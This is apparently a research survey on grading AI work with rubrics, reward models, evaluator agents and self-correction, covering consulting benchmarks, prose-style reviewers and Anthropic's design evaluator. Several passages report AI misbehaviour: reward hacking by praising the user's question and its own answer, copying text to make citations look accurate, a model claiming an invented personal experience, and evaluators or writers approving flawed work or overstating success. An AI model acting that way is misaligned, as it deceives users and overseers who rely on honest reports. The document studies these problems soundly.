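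The final criterion requires the report to give both frequency and lift and to include at least one pair with a lift above 1, but it no longer specifies which pair. The report must also recognise that bakery items and coffee often sell together without a positive association, which is true for both sets of baskets. The correction removes a false rejection, but it doesn't require the analyst to justify the choice of baskets, even though that choice reverses the advice about tea.

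Jia and colleagues used the finished criteria to select which solutions to train on. Without this verification, the trained model's score fell from 55.1 to 50.0 on a test of multi-step data analysis and from 51.9 to 47.5 on a test of professional tasks. The comparison covers the whole procedure, so it doesn't show how much of the difference came from correcting bad criteria.

### Consulting tasks with planted traps

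Asthana and colleagues tested whether agents could do a management consultant's work. Their benchmark, from May 2026, has 70 tasks, each with two to four files from a fictional client. Experts wrote an average of 14.9 yes-or-no checks per task. A program could apply many of these, but in this study a consultant applied them.

The consultant also scored each answer from 0 to 3 on five scales: accuracy of the data and sources, soundness of the reasoning, relevance, correctness of the calculations and other operations, and whether a client could use the result. To be accepted, an answer had to pass at least 80% of the checks and average at least 2.5 on the scales, with no zeros.

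Many of the tasks contain traps. In one, a fashion company ships 4,500 containers a year from Shenzhen to Rotterdam. A fixed contract costs $2,200 per container, or $9.9 million in total. The spot market costs $1,100 per container plus 1.8 tons of fuel. The client's policy file contains a placeholder fuel price of $400 a ton but requires the agent to look up the current price. With the placeholder, the spot market costs $8.19 million and appears cheaper. At $620 a ton, it costs $9.97 million, so the company should sign the fixed contract.

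The trap tests whether the agent read the policy, but its expected answer, the fixed contract, is cheaper only when fuel costs more than about $611 a ton. Asthana and colleagues put the mid-2026 price at roughly $600 to $650. At $600 the spot market is cheaper, so a check that requires the fixed contract would reject a correct analysis.

Another task compares a call centre with the best in its industry. The main slide gives 5.5 minutes as the best average call time, but an appendix corrects this to 6.2 because the first figure left out complex calls and some other work. The centre's own average is 6.8 minutes, so the real gap is 0.6 minutes, not 1.3. Finding the correction takes careful reading, but writing the recommendation takes much less judgement because the task dictates the report's last line word for word, including the advice to use AI call routing.

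| Agent | Checks passed | Average expert score (0–3) | Answers with a zero | Answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 deep research | 60.2% | 1.89 | 10.0% | 15.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro deep research | 58.2% | 1.68 | 30.0% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with search | 48.6% | 1.55 | 41.4% | 12.9% |

The acceptance rates are too close to rank the three agents, and on 45 of the 70 tasks none of them produced an acceptable answer. Stronger models have come out since.

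The share of checks passed and the average expert score usually rose together, with a correlation of 0.80, but they diverged among the best answers. Of the 210 answers, 59 passed at least 80% of the checks, but only 29 of those were good enough on the expert scales. A verifier that accepted answers on that 80% threshold alone would have passed about as many unacceptable answers as acceptable ones. Of the 30 unacceptable answers, 13 were adequate on every scale but not strong enough overall, and 12 fell below 2 on exactly one scale (five on execution, four on data and three on usability).

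The correlation probably overstates how well the checks can substitute for an expert. One consultant gave both kinds of score, and a reviewer then looked for inconsistencies, such as a low mark for execution on an answer that had passed most of its numerical checks. This procedure makes the two scores more similar. The reviewer also didn't score the answers independently, so the study doesn't measure how often two consultants would agree.

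### How well models apply experts' criteria

*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely model graders match human graders when marking research reports. People with strong science backgrounds wrote 2,593 criteria for 101 tasks, which range from market research to historical analysis. Nine annotators then marked 303 reports from three commercial agents, and three models marked the same reports.

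When each criterion was marked either met or not met, the models reached a macro-F1 between 0.72 and 0.76 against the human verdicts. Adding a "partially satisfied" grade lowered this to between 0.53 and 0.57. Some of the drop occurs because three verdicts leave more room for disagreement than two. Still, the result is another reason to split a criterion with several requirements into separate criteria instead of offering partial credit.

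Most of the criteria the models misjudged concerned things the user hadn't asked for but an informed reader would expect, such as the side effects of a treatment, but the rubrics contain many such criteria. The models' error rate was slightly higher on criteria about references and about combining information from several sources. For these, the grader has to not just find a particular fact in the text but decide whether a reference is adequate, or whether a report combines its sources or only lists them.

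The wording of the criteria mattered too. Adding short examples to the criteria raised macro-F1 by 0.01 to 0.03 when there were two grades. But when a model rewrote the expert's criteria at greater length, agreement fell by about 0.2, which Sharma and colleagues attribute to changes in meaning and emphasis.

### Criteria that change during training

A fixed rubric can't reward evidence that its writer didn't know about. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) tried to solve this by adding criteria to the rubric while training a research agent with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

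Before training, a search gathers documents on each question, and GPT-4.1 uses them to write criteria that apply throughout training. During training, the agent makes several attempts at the question. GPT-4.1 reads those attempts, the evidence the agent retrieved and the existing criteria, then writes new criteria that separate the better attempts from the worse ones. Some of the new criteria reward useful information the agent found, and others penalise faults.

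Suppose the agent makes four attempts at the night-bus question and only one finds the fare cut. GPT-4.1 can now add a criterion that the report must mention it. The four attempts score 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the attempt with the better evidence is rated higher. If all four state the number of trips, a criterion for that doesn't distinguish between them, because each scores 1. After each round, the system drops any added criterion on which all attempts score the same, and keeps a limited number of those with the largest standard deviation. This makes good use of what the agent finds, but if no attempt finds the fare cut, comparing them won't reveal that it is missing.

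New criteria can also catch unexpected faults. In a small experiment on one question, which asked for a survey article, some answers contained Python code. The system added a criterion against irrelevant code, and answers containing code became less common. It can penalise reward hacking in the same way, for example when an agent copies retrieved text word for word to make its citations look accurate.

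A model wrote more specific criteria when it searched first. Of the criteria written without search, 22% stated a particular fact that the report should contain, compared with 56% of those written after a search and 52% of those added during training. A criterion that requires a particular fact, like the one about demand charges in the charging brief, is harder to satisfy with a vague sentence.

Shao and colleagues measured modest gains. They first compared fixed rubrics over 500 training steps, using the average score on four tests. The model's score rose from 54.7 to 55.6 with criteria written without a search, and to 56.7 with criteria written after one. Nearly all of the improvement came from a test on scientific literature. In a longer comparison, the model scored up to 2 points higher when criteria were added during training than with the fixed search-based criteria, and the gap grew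 as training went on.

The finished agent improved much more, from 53.9 to 65.6, so changing the criteria probably explains only part of the improvement. The tests also use rubrics. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that ResearchQA, for example, takes many of its criteria from published review articles. The gains therefore show that the agent covers more of what such rubrics list, which may not be everything a reader wants.

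### Accurate reports that miss the point

An agent can make every claim in a report easy to verify by saying very little. DR Tulu's separate reward for citations shows how this could happen. It is

*R* = 0.6 × *F* + 0.4 × *V*,

where *V* is the share of citations that point to a source the agent actually retrieved. *F* is the average mark for the claims, and a claim gets 1 if its source is relevant and fully supports it and 0 if the source doesn't support it at all.

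A report earns the full reward of 1 for a single trivial, well-supported claim. If it makes ten claims and two are unsupported, its *F* is 0.8 and it earns 0.88, even if the other eight answer the question well. The night-bus paragraph would earn 1 if the agent corrected its facts and deleted the conclusion, but the council would then have no advice. DR Tulu also used rubrics, which counter this problem. Switching off the citation reward made little difference to its test scores.

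Sharma and colleagues' results suggest that the objection applies to real reports. Perplexity's agent had the most accurate citations, at 90%, but the lowest rubric score, 56.6%. Gemini's citations were 81% accurate, but its reports scored 67.7%. Gemini gave 111 citations on average and Perplexity 31, so Gemini's reports contained about three times as many accurate citations and about seven times as many inaccurate ones. The rubric may favour Gemini's reports because they are longer, averaging about 7,500 words to Perplexity's 1,800, though a reader with ten minutes might prefer the shorter report.

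A good overall score doesn't guarantee sound citations. In Rao and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research mode had the highest rate of apparently invented links of any agent, 13.3%, but also one of the top quality scores on the benchmark that supplied the questions. It makes sense to check claims and coverage separately and to require a minimum on each.

The consulting benchmark suggests that yes-or-no checks can also keep a report relevant if they are based on the question. Among the answers that passed at least 80% of the checks, none fell short on relevance or reasoning alone. The checks covered the expected decision and the planted trap, so an accurate answer to a different question could not score well. But the experts had already solved those tasks when they wrote the checks. Nobody has a worked solution for a new question about a real city's buses, so a verifier must search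 for other explanations itself before it can penalise a report for omitting the fare cut.

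## Prose style: judging and training good writing

A report can have sound facts, sources and reasoning and still be tiresome to read. Here are two invented ways to tell the city council what the night-bus figures show. One is plain:

> Trips on the night buses rose from 40,000 to 50,000 last year. The city had extended the hours and halved the fares in the same month, so nobody can tell which change brought the passengers. Before paying for longer hours everywhere, the council should try them on one more route for six months without changing the fares there.

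The other sounds more official:

> Night-bus trips rose by 25% last year, from 40,000 to 50,000. Operating hours were extended and fares were halved in the same month, so it is unclear which change drove the increase. To find out, the council should pilot extended hours on one additional route for six months, with fares unchanged.

Both paragraphs have 66 words. Both would also get full marks on a checklist that required the two trip figures, the size of the rise, both changes, the doubt about the cause and a six-month trial. Most editors would probably still choose the plain version. The official one contains phrases that add nothing, such as "to support informed decision-making", and the phrase "two key changes" appears before the changes are named. In the plain one, a "but" links the fare cut to the longer hours, so the reader sees the problem as soon as it arises.

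A checklist would need a different kind of item to separate them. An agent can get around a ban on particular phrases by replacing "key" with "critical". An item requiring the fare cut and the doubt it raises to share a sentence would be useless for the next paragraph, and nobody would think of it without seeing both versions. A general item would have to be something like "no unnecessary words". *CARE* (2026), a method in which a model improves rubrics by comparing answers, instructs that model to avoid "unnecessary", "appropriate" and "good" because they can't be judged objectively. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) still scores "necessity" on a seven-point scale, with full marks only if removing any part would noticeably weaken the answer. That scale would probably mark the official version down for padding, but it doesn't cover the "but".

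### How far experts agree

A style verifier needs expert judgments to copy, and experts agree only moderately. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to compare literary excerpts of up to 450 words, one by a person and one by an AI. The writers' agreement on which excerpt was better written, measured by kappa, was 0.41, and it rose to 0.67 in a second round with better AI excerpts. For comparison, the two physicians who marked medical answers in Japan had a kappa of 0.51. The study's 516 college-educated general readers agreed barely more than chance, with a kappa of 0.08 in the first round and 0.12 in the second.

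*RAVEL* (2026) reports higher agreement, a kappa of 0.71, among 36 people with writing expertise who scored AI-written texts. Each scored nine responses to the same request, and the responses may have differed more in quality than two polished literary excerpts do.

Judges can disagree even when they use the same criteria. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025), three annotators used a shared set of codes for faults such as wordiness, bias and poor structure. When they decided whether news texts were "slop", the kappas for the three pairs of annotators were −0.15, 0.06 and 0.29. The annotators weighed the faults differently. One gave a lot of weight to poor information, while another mostly objected to wordiness.

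Written standards work better for questions of fact. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), two experts applied editorial standards that other people had written to two questions that require no taste in prose. On a measure similar to kappa, their agreement was 0.83 for classifying the type of a source and 0.69 for deciding whether a state controls it.

It is less clear whether training helps. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), from ByteDance, gave 11 annotators eight hours of training, including 50 practice texts and group discussion of their disagreements. But its dataset includes only pairs of texts for which at least two of three annotators preferred the same one, so it can't show how often trained annotators agree. Better evidence comes from research on food-safety inspectors, cited in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues,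 2026). Inspectors who applied the same written code to identical conditions disagreed 60% of the time. Reviewing one another's work reduced the disagreement, but adding more rules did not. Editors might benefit from the same practice, although food hygiene has more definite right answers than prose.

### Experts and ordinary readers

The experts and general readers in the study of literary excerpts differed in their preferences as well as in how much they agreed. The 28 writers had each imitated award-winning authors, working from 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and an outline of the content. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same material. General readers chose the AI excerpt as better written in 50% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the model. A companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), reports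 that the experts chose the human excerpt 82.7% of the time.

The two groups also gave different reasons. Ordinary readers mostly mentioned flow, organisation and clarity, while the experts wrote about narrative voice, the inner life of characters, imagery and syntax. An agent that learned from the ordinary readers and one that learned from the experts would therefore learn different things, even if every judge were honest and careful.

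The researchers then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, which reversed the experts' preference. Experts now preferred the AI's writing an estimated 58% of the time, and general readers an estimated 70%. Clichés seem to be part of the explanation. Before this training, experts tended to reject texts that an AI-detection program flagged as AI-written, and cliché density accounted for about 16% of that effect. After the training, cliché density contributed almost nothing to the effect, and the program flagged 3% of the AI texts, down from 97%.

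The trained models had one advantage in the test, because each had learned from nearly everything its author had published, while the human writers had to imitate another author using 20 excerpts. The result also covers only short passages. But ordinary readers have preferred AI writing outside this experiment too. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a blind New York Times quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI's.

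### Predicting which text people will prefer

The largest supply of judgements about stories comes from ordinary readers. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) used votes from a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to prompts. They paired stories written for the same prompt and treated the one with more votes as better. Both stories needed at least ten votes, and the totals had to differ by at least 25%. The winner also had to be the newer story, so that it hadn't had more time to collect votes. About 65% of the winners were longer than the losers, so they removed pairs until length no longer favoured either side. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing.

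The simplest of their trained reviewers gives each story a score, *r*. The chance that readers prefer story A to story B is then

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B)),

which is the formula for chess ratings on a different scale. Training adjusts the model to reduce −log *P* for the story that actually won. If the winner scores 2 and the loser 1, *P* is 0.73 and the penalty is 0.31. If the scores are the other way round, the penalty is 1.31. Nobody has to tell the model why one story is better.

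The best reviewer of this kind predicted the winner 78% of the time, compared with 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general-purpose model tested. When a trained reviewer wrote out its reasoning before choosing, its accuracy fell to 72%. Perhaps the reasons it wrote out were different from the reasons for readers' votes.

The reviewer did less well on new stories. For each of 40 prompts, the researchers had AI models write 64 stories and used the reviewer to pick the best and the worst. Online readers preferred the story it ranked best 57% of the time and the one it ranked worst 41% of the time. That is a small gap between the top and bottom of 64 stories, although Claude's choices did no better than chance.

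Professional edits can also serve as training examples. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained reviewers on 1,000 of 1,282 AI-written paragraphs that professional writers had improved, each scored for quality before and after editing. They tested the reviewers on 4,729 comparisons from five collections, four judged by experts and one by the public. The best reviewer averaged 74.3% accuracy, compared with 64.3% for OpenAI's o3 and 40.9% for GPT-4o.

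The average combines very different scores from the five collections. One collection compares human with AI writing, and the experts chose the human text. The trained reviewer scored 99.8% on it, but an AI-detection program scored 100%, so a reviewer can do well there just by recognising AI text. GPT-4o scored 7.5% because it nearly always preferred the AI's version. Without that collection, the trained reviewer's average falls to about 68%. It scored 51% on the comparisons judged by the public, no better than guessing. Learning from professional edits evidently teaches a reviewer little about what the public likes.

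*Beyond Correctness* tests models on 1,800 pairs of texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese. The texts are all grammatical, factually sound and similar in length, so models can't rely on those easier clues. The usual scoring models averaged 52.7% accuracy, and general-purpose models 53.9%. A model that reasons before it decides reached 81.8% in English, but two others of the same type scored only 56.8% and 62.5%, so reasoning alone can't explain the high score. The scoring models' average may be unreliable, because the published results give two of them identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error.

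| Test | Whose preferences | Pairs | Best general-purpose model | Best specialised reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LitBench | Reddit voters | 2,480 | 73% | 78% |
| Writing Quality Benchmark | Experts, with one public collection | 4,729 | 64.3% | 74.3% |
| WritingPreferenceBench, English part | Trained annotators | 1,200 | 68.7% | 81.8% |

Most of these figures predate the current models. Newer work looks more closely at what the tests measure. *StoryAlign* (2026) reports that a widely used story-scoring method picked the better story in 94% of pairs when AI had written both, but in only 54% when a person had written one. Other projects collect people's reasons as well as their choices. *EnGRICH* (2026) trains reviewers with critiques from people, and *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) tests its reviewer on 500 pairs of stories for which professional screenwriters explained their preferences.

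*WritingBench* (2025), by contrast, states its criteria. A model writes new criteria for each request, so a legal notice and a love poem are judged differently, and a second model gives each answer a mark from 1 to 10 with a justification. This avoids Sadler's complaint about using one list for every essay. But the second model was trained on 50,000 examples collected using language models, so a high mark mostly shows that an answer matches what language models rate as good writing.

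### Training with a style rubric

In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) tried to teach style by describing it. They used more than 10,000 rubrics and about 5,000 training examples to train a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters to write less mechanically. One rubric describes a "Plain Narrative" style with short, plain sentences, concrete details, restrained emotion and insights that emerge from experience instead of a lecture. A model marks the voice, ideas and language from 1 to 5 and is told to penalise clichés and anything that feels artificial.

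Under some of the rubrics, failing one essential criterion can cancel the whole reward, and extra marks for a quality the text already has in abundance can count for less. These rules partly answer Sadler's objection that adding up marks lets a strength compensate for a fatal weakness, but they don't help the judge recognise a natural rhythm.

The trained model's score rose from 77.8 to 81.9 on a creative-writing test and from 75.7 to 80.1 on WritingBench. Models grade both tests. According to *SPARD* (2026), the creative-writing test has only 32 prompts. Huang and colleagues also collected human feedback on their model's answers, but found that standard benchmarks did not consistently reflect it.

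A sample answer raises more doubt than the scores do. A user asked the model when in its life it had felt most alive. The original model said it has no such experiences and invited the user to describe one, while the trained model told a story about a solo trek in the Swiss Alps. The story has plenty of physical detail, as the rubric requires, but it also has the clichés and grand statements that the rubric forbids, such as "a symphony of ache" and a description of each step as "a testament to the fragile, glorious act of living". The trained model's answer is also less honest than the original's, because it presents an invented experience as the model's own. The style rubric has no criterion against that.

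Early in training, the model learned to hack the reward by praising the user's question at the start of its answer and adding notes about how well organised the answer was. Wang and colleagues had to plant a bonus for self-praise in their experiment on reward hacking, but this model learned to praise itself without one. The researchers wrote a separate check for both habits and gave a reward of zero to any answer that showed either. Training then became more stable, though the check catches only the two habits they had noticed.

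Training for style also conflicted with training to follow instructions. A version trained only on creativity and empathy lost about 6 points on each of two tests of following precise instructions, while one trained only on instructions lost 2 points on a test of emotional intelligence. Huang and colleagues reduced the conflict by training the model to follow instructions first and training for style afterwards.

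### Training from comparisons

A reviewer model trained on pairs of texts can supply the reward in place of a rubric, or choose among drafts. The professional-edit project used one to choose among edited versions of 100 drafts. A model edited each draft 20 times by marking weak phrases and replacing them, and the reviewer picked the version it rated best. Nine professional writers then ranked that version against a random edit and the original draft, without knowing which was which. The reviewer's choice had an average rank of 1.58, the random edit 2.09 and the original 2.26, where 1 is best.

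So editing helped a little and choosing well helped more. The reviewer's scores were also a better guide when they were further apart. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring of two versions only 55% of the time when the scores were within half a point of each other, but 80% of the time when the gap was above three points. An agent could use this gap to decide when to stop revising or ask an editor. These results don't show how reliable the reviewer would be as a reward, because thousands of training steps would put much more pressure on it than choosing among 20 edits does.

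Length is the most obvious thing such a reviewer can learn by mistake. When Fein and colleagues trained one on story pairs not balanced for length, it strongly preferred the longer story in most cases. Training on rubrics can make answers longer or shorter. The medical answers in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment almost tripled in length, but *Autorubric* (2026) trained a model on instruction-following rubrics and its answers became 33% shorter. Developers also try to control length through the judge's instructions. *Writing-RL* (2025) tells its judge to ignore length and to count severe repetition as a defeat.

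Sameness is harder to see because each text can look fine by itself. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) collected 1,400 very short stories from seven versions of two small models, saved at different stages of training. Later training made the stories more predictable (each next word was easier to guess), but it barely changed how much the same models favoured predictable writing when they acted as judges. This makes the judge's own preference a less likely cause of the similarity among AI stories, at least in models of this size. A reward can still produce sameness without that preference, because the writer gains most by repeating whatever scored well before.

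A reviewer that marks one text at a time can't detect repetition across texts. If the council receives 40 memos that all open with a number and close with a trial on one route, each memo might deserve its good score. The reviewer has to compare the memos to find the fault.

### Can a model learn taste from examples?

Spangher and colleagues provide the best evidence that examples contain information that written criteria leave out. They collected 2.8 million texts with 317 million human judgements, including votes, prizes and editors' decisions, in fields from fiction to mathematics. For each task, they compared a reviewer that could use only explicit criteria with one that could also learn directly from the texts and judgements.

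The researchers gave the explicit criteria a fair chance. They used four methods to search the examples for qualities that predicted success, then turned each quality into both a program and an instruction for a model. In Reddit stories, these qualities included a rhythm that holds when read aloud and small tensions that keep the reader going. They also estimated what further searching would add, with a method that ecologists use to count animals. If nearly every animal in a new catch has been caught before, few remain to be found.

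For votes on the stories, 144 criteria gave an AUC of 0.665, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Searching for more criteria would have raised this only to about 0.668. The reviewer that also learned from the texts reached 0.792, so the criteria accounted for 57% of its improvement over guessing (0.165/0.292). Some of the difference came from clues unrelated to quality. Allowing for 70 of these lowered the full reviewer's score by about 0.05, which still left it clearly ahead of the criteria.

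One prompt about a necromancer shows what the criteria can miss. Of 22 stories, the one that scored highest on the criteria was a scene between a master and an apprentice, with full marks for rising tension and payoff but zero for both criteria about voice. The full reviewer's top choice was a first-person account with no dialogue and the opposite pattern of marks. Each method ranked the other's top choice around tenth. Nobody asked readers which of the two was better, but in groups of stories that people had voted on, the full reviewer picked the winner 6 percentage points more often than the criteria did.

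The gap doesn't prove that the model has acquired an editor's tacit knowledge, and Spangher and colleagues don't claim it does. When two annotators studied texts that the full reviewer rated highly but the written criteria undervalued, they often named clear writing, a twist or a new idea. People can state those qualities, even if they can't say exactly what makes a twist work. For expert-made lists of the best stories, the written criteria predicted the choices as well as the full reviewer did. The gap was largest where crowds voted, so some of it may reflect what becomes popular on Reddit.

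The writing of models trained on individual authors supports the same conclusion. The models received an author's books and descriptions of what happened in each passage, but no rules for good prose, and expert readers came to prefer their work. Together, these results suggest that a model can learn taste that nobody has written down.

### Whose taste should it learn?

When a reviewer learns from people's choices, someone must still decide whose choices to use, and averaging them can produce a poor target. Suppose 60% of council members prefer the plain memo and 40% the official one. A reviewer that fits their choices exactly gives the plain version a score 0.41 higher, since log(0.6/0.4) is 0.41. That gap reflects the 60/40 split, but an agent that maximises the score will write the plain version every time.

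The average can also reject writing that a minority loves and a publisher might reasonably want. If 30 readers think a strange story is the best they have read this year and 70 slightly prefer a competent one, the strange story loses 70 to 30, because a comparison doesn't record how strongly anyone feels.

This is a practical problem because general readers agree so little (kappa is near 0.1) that even a precise prediction of their average preference is a poor guide to what a particular reader will choose. Adding experts to the same pool doesn't solve it, since the two groups can prefer opposite texts. Even a reviewer that predicted every Reddit vote would have learned the taste of a forum whose users, according to Fein and colleagues, are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged.

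This is an objection to pooling tastes, not to learning from examples. A newspaper could train a reviewer on its own editors' changes, and a council could train one on memos its members found useful. The professional-edit project needed only 1,000 edited paragraphs, and adapting a model to a single author usually cost less than $100. A small collection of examples from the right people may well be more useful than millions of votes from everyone else, though a reviewer trained on one editor would also copy that editor's bad habits.

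Even one expert's taste can depend on what she knows about a text. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers after telling them that they had preferred AI-written excerpts. Some questioned their criteria for good writing, and many lost confidence in their ability to recognise it. Others began to value the process and intention behind a text more than its style. The original comparisons were blind, so a reviewer trained on them would learn what these writers liked before they knew who had written it.

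## Web design: Anthropic's separate evaluator agent

A web page can meet every stated requirement and still look generic. In March 2026 Prithvi Rajasekaran, an engineer at Anthropic, described how he got the company's model Claude to design more distinctive pages. By default, Claude produced safe layouts that worked but looked bland. Asking it to judge its own designs didn't help, because it confidently praised work that a person would see was mediocre. DeepSeek had dealt with a similar habit in mathematics by rewarding its model for honest self-assessment, but Rajasekaran had a second agent judge the designs instead.

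### Four criteria and a browser

Rajasekaran found the question "Is this design beautiful?" too hard to answer consistently, so he replaced it with four criteria:

- Design quality: the colours, type, layout and images form a coherent whole with its own mood.
- Originality: the page shows deliberate choices. Unmodified stock components fail, and so do telltale signs of AI design such as purple gradients over white cards.
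- Craft: the spacing, contrast and hierarchy of type are technically sound.
- Functionality: users can find the main actions and complete tasks without guessing.

He gave the most weight to design quality and originality, because Claude already did well on the other two. Both agents saw the criteria.

Words like "coherent" and "deliberate" leave a lot for the evaluator to decide. Rajasekaran therefore calibrated it with a few examples, each with a detailed score breakdown. These brought the evaluator's judgement closer to his own and reduced drift in its scores from round to round.

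In each round, the designer built a page. The evaluator then opened it in a browser, moved around it, took screenshots, scored it on the four criteria and wrote a detailed critique. After reading the critique, the designer either refined the page or, if the approach wasn't working, switched to a completely different style. A run took 5 to 15 rounds and up to four hours.

One request was for a Dutch art museum's website. After nine rounds the designer had a clean, polished, dark landing page, roughly what Rajasekaran expected. In the tenth round it discarded that page and built a gallery drawn in perspective, with a checkered floor and pictures on the walls. Visitors moved between rooms through doorways instead of scrolling. Rajasekaran had not seen Claude make such a leap when it had only one attempt.

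### Middle versions and a shared look

The evaluator's scores generally rose over the rounds before levelling off. Later designs tended to be better, but Rajasekaran regularly preferred a version from the middle of a run to the last one. The designs also grew more complicated as the designer responded to criticism. It makes sense to save every version and compare them at the end, because a loop that keeps only the last one would lose the earlier versions he preferred.

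Phrases in the criteria such as "the best designs are museum quality" unexpectedly pushed the pages towards one look, even though originality was among the most heavily weighted criteria. An evaluator that scores one page at a time can't detect that the pages resemble each other, as with the council's 40 similar memos.

The first version in a run, made before any feedback, was already noticeably better than a page designed without the criteria, so some of the improvement came from telling the designer what to aim for. Rajasekaran doesn't say how much the evaluator added.

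His account is one engineer's report, not a controlled trial. He wrote the criteria, tuned the evaluator to his own taste and judged the results himself, without blind ratings. He doesn't say how many runs produced anything as surprising as the gallery.

### Faults found and then excused

Rajasekaran next used the same arrangement to build complete web applications. The evaluator now clicked through the running application as a user would, looked for bugs, and failed the work if its score on any criterion fell below a fixed threshold.

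The evaluator was a poor tester at first. It would find a real fault, dismiss it as minor, and approve the work. It also tended to test only the obvious features. Rajasekaran read its logs, looked for judgments he disagreed with, and rewrote its instructions. After several rounds he found its grading reasonable, though it still missed small layout problems and bugs in deeply nested features. A separate evaluator is lenient too, but he found it much easier to make an evaluator sceptical than to make a designer critical of its own work.

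In one comparison, he asked for a program for making retro video games. A single agent produced an app that looked fine, but the characters in its games didn't respond to the controls. The full system produced a game he could play, at more than 20 times the cost. The full system also included a planning agent that expanded his one-sentence request into 16 features, so the evaluator wasn't the only difference between the two.

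The evaluator became less useful when Anthropic released a better model. With Claude Opus 4.5, it caught important faults throughout a build. Opus 4.6 could do more of the work reliably alone, so the evaluator only added expense on the parts the model could handle, though it still helped with parts at the edge of the model's ability. Rajasekaran therefore moved the evaluation to the end of the build instead of running it after every stage.

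He tested the simpler system on a music production program. The test took about four hours and cost $124. The evaluator found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button didn't capture any sound. But Claude can't hear, so the evaluator was little help in judging whether the music was good.

### Outcomes, the product version

Since May 2026 Anthropic has sold the idea as a product called Outcomes. It ran the loop for the charging brief in the opening example. The user must supply a rubric. Each time the agent finishes a version, a new grader with its own context judges every criterion separately, and the agent receives an explanation of which ones failed.

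According to Anthropic's documentation, the loop stops after 3 rounds by default, and a user can raise the limit to 20. If the work hasn't passed by then, the session ends with a label that records this, and a developer should check the label before using the files. Nowicki and Bhat add that if every run reaches the limit with the same kind of fault, the agent can't act on the feedback, and more rounds will only cost more.

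Rajasekaran could correct his evaluator with scored examples and new instructions. In Outcomes, the rubric is the only way to steer the grader, which uses the same model as the writer. Nowicki and Bhat therefore advise users to name in the rubric the shortcuts a writer might take, such as replacing a dead source with a copy from another site. They also suggest listing what the grader should ignore, so that it doesn't send work back over trivial style issues.

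For users who don't have a rubric, Anthropic suggests giving Claude an example of good work, asking what makes it good, and turning the analysis into criteria. The company finds that this often works better than starting from nothing. The medical experiment by Gunjal and colleagues supports the advice, since criteria derived from a reference answer worked better in training than criteria written without one. In design, though, a rubric based on a single example could require an incidental feature, such as one museum site's dark background. Using several good examples that look different would make this less likely.

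Anthropic reports that, besides the gain of up to 10 percentage points mentioned earlier, Outcomes raised task success in its internal tests by 8.4% for Word documents and 10.1% for PowerPoint files. It also says the method works for subjective qualities, such as whether a design follows visual guidelines, but gives no figures for these.

According to Nowicki and Bhat, a writer that is shown the rubric and asked to check its own work will still report success whenever it believes it has succeeded, and won't reopen a source it thinks it quoted correctly. Other researchers have tested this kind of claim more carefully than Anthropic has.

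### Asking a model to correct itself

The best-known early result comes from *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Models answered questions, reviewed their answers and answered again, without any outside information. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on a test of common sense fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review. Accuracy rose when the researchers used the answer key to stop the process as soon as an answer was right. The models could sometimes correct a wrong answer, but they couldn't tell when an answer was already right.

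Those models are now obsolete, and later results are more mixed. A simple formula helps explain why. If *p* is the share of answers that are right at first, *r* the share of wrong answers that a revision repairs, and *h* the share of right answers that it spoils, accuracy changes by

(1 − *p*)*r* − *ph*.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives figures for 29 open models. Two of them show how much the starting point matters:

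| Model and task | Right at first | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, school mathematics | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B, yes-or-no reading questions | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 points |

Both models corrected the same share of their wrong answers, and the larger one changed a far smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy still fell because it had many more right answers to begin with. Overall, revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on the reading questions, 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. The formula also fits Rajasekaran's experience with Opus 4.6, since checking helps less when the first attempt is usually good.

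Self-correction works much better when the model can check an answer against explicit conditions. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on logic puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check. A second attempt removed about two thirds of the errors on average, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%. But in Codenames, a word game in which a player gives a one-word clue and several clues may be reasonable, the same model changed its clue about 99% of the time and scored slightly worse. Most of the other models improved a little. Stav and colleagues didn't test long writing or design, but these seem closer to Codenames than to the puzzles.

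Agents still benefit from being told when they are wrong. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the code from the one before. The agents completed 51% of the chains on average. They completed 59% when they were told that a request had failed and given one chance to repair it, although they also broke working code somewhat more often. This feedback came from hidden tests. The models could not have supplied it themselves, because they were right only 53% of the time when asked whether a finished piece of code was correct.

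### What a fresh context adds

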